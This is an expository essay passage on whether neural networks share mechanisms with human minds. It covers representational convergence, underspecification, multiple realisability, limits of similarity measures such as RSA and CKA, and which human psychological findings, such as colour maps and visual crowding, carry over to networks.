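*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of the reported convergence came from how researchers calculated it. Many similarity scores rise with the number of values in a layer, even when the two networks contain unrelated random numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. A 12-layer and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Bigger networks are usually more capable, so both effects make capable networks look more alike.

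To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the best score many times. The score that shuffled data rarely exceeded became the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

If the observed score is 0.50 and shuffled data often reach 0.40, the calibrated score is about 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a standard score based on the similarities between all pairs of items, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

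According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), that conclusion may draw the wrong distinction. Shared neighbours differ from the other scores both in comparing nearby items and in ignoring exact distances. To separate these two differences, the researchers connected all the items in each network with the set of links that had the smallest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. Agreement on these links also grew with capability after calibration, but it weakened when the links had to have similar lengths. So networks seem to converge on which things belong together, both nearby and across the whole collection, and much less on how far apart they are.

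This is a real form of convergence, but it concerns what networks represent, and the steps that produce the representation can still differ. A language model and an image classifier may both place "canoe" near "paddle", although one starts from words and the other from pixels. The agreement is also only between networks, which can share traits that people lack, such as sensitivity to the faint patterns behind many adversarial examples. Huh and colleagues also caution that engineers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could produce human-like systems even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They expect that systems built for a single purpose may rely on shortcuts and not converge.

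### Many solutions with the same score

Underspecification is the situation in which many different solutions fit the training and test data equally well. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues introduced the problem with a model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow each day at a rate of about

β − 1/D

where β is the number of people that each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2. If β is 0.4 and D is 5, the rate is also 0.2, so early case counts fit both versions equally well. But in the standard model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 15% in the second.

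D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained many copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of damaged pictures, such as pixelated ones. Networks that diagnosed eye disease also differed in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data, and networks that diagnosed skin conditions differed in accuracy across skin types.

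Underspecification is compatible with the contravariance principle. Adding pixelated pictures and photos from unfamiliar cameras to the test makes the task harder in Cao and Yamins's sense and rules out some of the solutions that passed before. The two sides disagree about whether the tasks researchers normally use are hard enough. ImageNet seems not to be, since networks with nearly the same accuracy on it can differ several-fold in how well they recognise the layout of an object.

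Philosophers of mind have discussed a more general version of this problem since at least the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical to one particular state of the human brain, because an octopus may feel pain with a very different nervous system. The idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state is called multiple realisability. Lawrence Shapiro uses corkscrews to separate differences in material from differences in mechanism. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design work the same way, while a corkscrew with two levers draws the cork by a different mechanism from a simple one. If a network were like the aluminium corkscrew, findings about people's mechanism should carry over to it, and only a difference of design would be a reason to doubt that they do.

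The apparent number of designs also depends on how finely one describes them. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had exaggerated how much the physical basis of mental states varies, by describing mental states coarsely and brains in great detail. One can make the same mistake with networks, because any two mechanisms differ if one looks closely enough.

In 1981, Ned Block imagined an extreme case of equal performance with different mechanisms, a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

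Nobody could build Block's machine. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations of 1,000 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This does not affect Block's argument, which concerns what intelligence is and needs only a machine that is possible in principle. But it matters for evidence about real networks, because a system of limited size cannot pass a broad test on new inputs by looking up the answers. The network that memorised its training sums before it learned modular addition was a small version of Block's machine, and its failure on new sums revealed the memorisation. Ruling out a lookup table still leaves many possible mechanisms, including shortcuts and the overlapping rules of thumb that some language models use for arithmetic.

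### Measurements that miss the mechanism

Comparing a network's internal values with human judgments or brain recordings usually involves some fitting, because a network may contain the right information in the wrong proportions. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used 20 vision networks and the odd-one-out task to test whether this method can identify the right network when the answer is known.

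1. They fitted each network to 4.5 million human judgments by letting a table of weights remix its features, and added as much randomness as people's choices show.
2. They chose one of the fitted networks and used it to generate artificial judgments.
3. They fitted all 20 original networks to the artificial judgments from scratch.
4. They checked whether the network that had generated the judgments also predicted new ones best.

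With a few thousand judgments, the method identified the network that generated them in less than 20% of cases. With 100,000 judgments it was right in less than half, and even with 4.2 million it was right in less than 80%. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. When Avitan and Golan asked only which kind of training the generating network had received (with labels, without labels, or with pictures and text), the answer was right 73.7% of the time.

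Fitting makes the networks harder to tell apart because it pulls every network's arrangement of the objects towards the human one, and the networks it changed most were the hardest to identify. With the real human judgments, several networks came close to the best possible accuracy, and none was significantly ahead of all the others. Less fitting made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's judgments. Identifying the human mechanism is probably harder than identifying the correct network in the simulation, where it was always among the 20 candidates, because the human mechanism may not resemble any of them. The study covers only one task, and Avitan and Golan do not claim that the problem is equally severe for brain recordings. They recommend testing with pictures on which the models disagree, as in the experiments with controversial stimuli.

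Measures that need no such fitting can also miss differences. One is *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which measures how differently a system responds to the two pictures in each pair, then compares these differences between systems. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They trained one group normally and gave the other an extra goal that made individual units specialise in particular digits. Both groups got about 98.5% of digits right. The table compares each group with normally trained networks, using 20 networks per group. CKA and Procrustes are other common similarity measures. Bertram and colleagues propose the organisation measure, which is based on how the units' responses relate to one another.

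| | Normal training | Digit specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation measure | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the three standard measures changed significantly, although the units now divided up the work differently. The new measure unsurprisingly detected the change, because the extra training goal altered what it measures. The difference on blurred digits is small, and one could argue that both groups carry out the same computation with the work spread differently among the units. Still, the experiment shows that similarity scores can be high even when internal organisation has changed considerably. Bertram and colleagues also found that a well-chosen 5% or so of the neurons recorded in mouse retina or visual cortex scored nearly as high as the whole population.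 A good match may therefore reflect a small and unrepresentative part of a system.

Yamins and Nayebi point to errors in the opposite direction. RSA and CKA give extra weight to duplicated units, so two networks with the same kinds of unit in different numbers can look dissimilar. They also think the search for the right measure matters less than researchers suppose, because networks that agree on a loose measure should also have to agree on a strict one if the task is hard. Bertram's result does not refute them, since recognising handwritten digits is an easy task. But it shows that a researcher would need to know that the task was hard enough, and the networks economical enough, before relying on a loose measure.

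### From a human finding to a network

The argument from equal success moves from the same task to the same score, then to the same mechanism and the same psychological findings. Each step needs its own evidence.

People and a network do the same task only if the network sees the same pictures, chooses from the same answers, and responds to whatever defines the task for people. An experimenter can check the last condition by changing the instructions or the goal and seeing whether both people and the network change their answers. Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, often failed this check. The contravariance principle also requires that the problems that shaped the two systems match, and a network that learned only to label photographs faced a narrower problem than people did.

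A matching average is weak evidence that two systems perform equally. If a network and a person each get 194 of 200 pictures right, the margin of error on each score is about 2.4 percentage points either way. More importantly, on a test with equal numbers of clear and blurred pictures, two systems can each average 80% when one gets every clear picture and 60% of the blurred ones right, and the other does the reverse. Matching scores are stronger evidence of a shared solution when they hold across a range of conditions, including some that make people fail and some that are new to both systems.

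Inferring a shared mechanism from equal scores requires evidence about how each system gets its answers, such as responses to conflicting cues, agreement on individual errors, or the effects of changes made inside the network. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between models that only reproduce what a system does and models that identify the parts and organisation that produce it. Craver and David Kaplan held that a model explains a system only if its parts correspond to parts of the real mechanism. Cao and Yamins later allowed the correspondence to hold at a more abstract level.

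To transfer a finding between people and a neural network, only the part of the mechanism that produces the finding needs to match. People find sums harder when they involve a carry, but the addition method that Anthropic's researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku has no carrying step, so there is no reason to expect those sums to be harder for the model.

The last step is to repeat the human experiment on the network. One finding about colour has survived such a test. People see orange as closer to red than to blue, for example, and psychologists have mapped these distances between colours. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between colour words inside language models closely resembled the human map, and more so in larger models. Huh and colleagues reproduced the result with two kinds of language model, and also got roughly the same map from which colours occur near each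 other in photographs.

The finding transferred from people to the model although their mechanisms differ. People's colour vision starts from three types of light-sensitive cell in the eye, while a model trained only on text has never received any light. Both maps may reflect which colours go together in the world. So this match gives no reason to expect other facts about human colour vision to hold for the model, such as the greenish afterimage that people see after staring at something red.

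A finding about crowded displays failed to transfer. When people see something out of the corner of their eye, nearby objects make it harder to identify. In one version of the experiment, people see two short vertical lines, one above the other, and say whether the lower line is shifted left or right. Drawing a square around the lines makes the task much harder. Adding more squares in a row on either side makes it easier again, probably because the squares group together and the lines stand out from them.

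In 2020 Doerig and colleagues tested convolutional networks on displays of this kind. The first square made the networks worse, as it does people, but adding more squares did not restore their performance. Doerig and colleagues attribute this to the networks' design, in which each layer combines responses from neighbouring positions. Once the square and the lines are mixed together, later layers cannot separate them, however many squares there are. In another study, the same group found that capsule networks, which repeatedly regroup the parts of an image, did recover when squares were added, so the result for one design did not hold for the other.
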